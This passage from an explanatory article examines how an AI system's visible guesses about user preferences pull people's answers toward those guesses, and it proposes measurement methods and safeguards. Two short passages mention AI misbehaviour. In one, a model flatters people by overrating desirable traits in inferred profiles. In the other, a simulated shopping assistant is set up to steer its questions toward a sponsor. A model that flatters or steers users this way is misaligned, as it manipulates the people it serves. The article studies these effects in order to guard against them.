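| Experiment | Rating after low number | Rating after high number | Implied pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
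| Sitcom, system described as an early test | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.08 |
| Recommended shows | −0.12 | +0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | −0.53 | +0.53 | 0.35 |

The standardised effect was 0.71 for the sitcom when the number came first and 0.53 for the recommended shows, both at least medium by the usual conventions. The number had about the same effect when it appeared after the episode, too late to change how much people had enjoyed watching. It therefore seems to have changed how they reported their enjoyment. When the researchers described the system as in early development, the difference was no longer significant.

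Unaltered predictions did not shift the average rating of the recommended shows, but they could still have shifted individual ratings, because guesses that are right on average raise some people's ratings and lower others' by amounts that cancel.

The prices people say they would pay may be even easier to influence. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, with a real chance of having to buy. Those with above-median digits named prices 57% to 107% higher than those with below-median digits. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Later experiments on prices have not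 always found effects this large.

In another of their experiments, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third was given no figure. Everyone then set their own price nine times, for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40, and the gap showed no sign of closing with repetition. In the pull model, this makes a about 0.5, although people had seen the figure only once.

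The first figure people saw also kept affecting their prices after they had seen others. A further 44 people priced three noises after seeing 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the third noise, the rising group, who had just seen 90 cents, asked for 45 cents, while the falling group, who had just seen 10, asked for 63. If users treat a system's guesses in the same way, replacing a bad first guess with a better one will correct their answers less than the table above suggests.

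People's rankings were much more stable than their prices. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, whatever their digits. A learner will probably get more reliable answers by asking which of two journeys someone prefers than by naming a figure and asking what an hour is worth.

### Suggestions from language models

Few studies have tested language model priors directly. Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment that randomly varies a model's guess about people's tastes, shows them the guess, and gives their answers to a preference learner. Related evidence suggests that seeing the guess could shift people's answers substantially toward it.

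Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community conversations. When people worked unaided, the majority choice of five annotators included 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels. When annotators saw the suggestions, the majority choice included 81% to 87% of them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. One theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 occurrences without suggestions to 19 with them.

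The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against both sets of human labels. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and is at most 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its labels were the same. This is the false confirmation that the pull model predicts. However, these people were interpreting strangers' remarks, and they may hold firmer views about their own preferences.

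Shoppers often view products that an AI assistant suggests. *Straight to the Product* (2026) examined days on which people opened a product page at a store that an assistant had named to them. On 44% of those days, they viewed a product from the assistant's answer. When the researchers substituted a matched answer given to somebody else, the share was 1.5%. A recommender that learned from these visits would treat them as independent evidence of taste. Some shoppers may have asked about a product because they already wanted it, so the figures don't isolate the assistant's influence.

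Asking users whether they trust the advice may not reveal whether it influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), tailoring advice to users' context changed their decisions and raised their average rating of the advice's influence from 4.46 to 5.20, but hardly changed their ratings of its quality or their trust in it.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

The pull model assumes that θ exists, and many psychologists would dispute this. They hold that people construct many preferences when asked. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a shopper has only a range of acceptable prices in mind, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and settles on a figure when a decision requires one. If so, when a shopper answers $25 after seeing a suggestion of $25, the suggestion has not displaced a truer answer.

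*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives an example of how weakly people can be attached to a choice. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot responses and then justified their choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response and said the person had chosen it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps affected people's later choices and voting intentions.

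These were comparisons of unfamiliar text, where little was at stake. The stable rankings of keyboards and trackballs, and the film ratings that people repeated unprompted, show that people don't make up all their preferences on the spot. Even when a range of answers would suit someone equally well, it matters who picks the answer. A shop that displays a price from the top of the range will earn more than one that displays a price from the bottom, and customers will appear in its records as happy to pay.

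A better argument for showing guesses is that they can help people notice what they care about. Someone looking for a flat may not think of street noise until an agent mentions it. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, asked 20 employees of one organisation to rate their own communication style, then showed them a profile that a language model had inferred from their messages and meetings, with excerpts as evidence for each rating. The excerpts helped people find mistakes in the profile and led them to revise some of their self-ratings. But the model tended to overrate socially desirable traits, so people who revised their ratings towards the profile may have learned something about themselves or may have accepted a flattering description.

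### Telling help from distortion

One way to test whether suggestions help people recognise themselves or pull their answers towards the suggestion is to show some people a wrong one. If people are recognising themselves, they should accept accurate descriptions and reject inaccurate ones. The joke ratings look more like a pull, since they moved up or down in proportion to the error in the displayed number.

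The spread of answers also helps distinguish a pull towards the guess from a reminder. A pull towards one guess makes people's underlying answers more alike, shrinking their standard deviation by the share a. A reminder about street noise should spread the answers out, because some people realise that they mind it a great deal and others that they don't. Schroeder and colleagues found that answers became more alike. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested labels when unaided and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

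The most useful test is whether answers people give with help predict choices they later make without it. An answer's persistence alone proves little, because arbitrary prices lasted through nine rounds. Approval isn't enough either, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) found in *From Weights to Words*. Participants made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some saw three statements about what it implied, such as "You aren't into action intensity", and could keep or remove them. Others could change a level the system had already selected. The learner used this feedback as a prior, and the researchers compared its accuracy on held-out choices with that of a learner that used only the choices.

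| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove a statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change a preselected level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All four results except the loss on films were statistically significant. Reviewing the system's inferences can therefore help, mainly when the learner has few choices to learn from. But participants who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting profile, even though it predicted their choices no better. The held-out choices also came from the same session, so some of the gains could come from people acting in line with statements they had just approved. A follow-up a week later, with no statements shown, would be more convincing.

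### Asking before showing

The simplest safeguard is to record the person's answer before showing them any guess, as Gosling advises for human experts. Shang and colleagues did this for the whole questionnaire. Wojtowicz and colleagues did it one choice at a time. This fully protects only the first choice, because people make the second after reading statements about the first. A system that plans to ask five questions could ask all five before displaying the profile.

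Corrections people make after seeing the model's guess are still useful, but the learner should store them separately and give them their own weight. In the study of films and dilemmas, the feedback usually worked best with a much lower weight than the researchers used during the live sessions.

Neutral wording is another easy precaution. "Do you prefer short or long answers?" names both options, and "Does street noise matter to you?" raises a subject without suggesting an answer. The choice of question also matters. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated a shopping assistant instructed to ask about a sponsor's advantage but not its rival's. A more elaborate safeguard did no better than asking a neutral question from the start. The simulated users had fixed preferences, so the test doesn't show how wording affects real people.

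When a guess has to be visible, as with a default setting, a designer can measure how much it shifts people's answers. One direct way is to raise the displayed guess for a random half of users, lower it for the rest, and divide the difference between the two groups' average answers by the difference between the guesses they saw. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point and the displayed guesses are three points apart, 100 people in each group would give this ratio a standard error of about 0.05.

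Showing users guesses that the designer knows to be wrong is hard to defend outside a laboratory. The alternative is to hide the guess from a random group. Suppose that, among these users, answers rise by b points for each point in the hidden guess, and that among users who see it they rise by s points. Under the pull model, s = (1 − a) × b + a, so

a = (s − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.4 and s is 0.55, the pull is 0.25. Comparing only the two groups' average answers could miss that pull, for the same reason that accurate predictions left the average rating unchanged.

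### Building the pull into the likelihood

Once a designer has an estimate of a, the learner can allow for it. With numerical answers, the corrected estimate from the person's feedback is

θ = (average answer − a × g) / (1 − a)

In the example, (35 − 0.25 × 80) / 0.75 recovers the true taste of 20. The correction also magnifies the noise, so ten answers given after seeing the guess carry as much information as 5.6 given without it. For choices, the learner can add a constant c to the utility of whichever option the system suggested. If two options are otherwise equal and c is 0.4, the predicted chance of choosing the suggested one is 60%, and the learner attributes the extra 10 percentage points to the suggestion rather than to taste.

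A wrong value of a produces a new error. Assuming 0.15 in the example gives a taste of 27, and assuming 0.35 gives 11. Among the joke raters, the correlation between the shift in the displayed number and the shift in the rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so the learner should treat a as uncertain for each person. It cannot estimate a from answers to one fixed guess, because answers around 35 fit a taste of 20 with a pull of 0.25 as well as they fit a taste of 35 with no pull. Collecting a few answers before showing the guess would distinguish the two explanations.

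*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) tested a similar correction on a different task. A prediction system showed people information from its training data, and they then told it which features were relevant. A model of the user separated what they already knew from what they had just seen. The proof-of-concept study suggested that this could improve predictions, but it dealt with people's knowledge, and the method has not yet been tried on their preferences.
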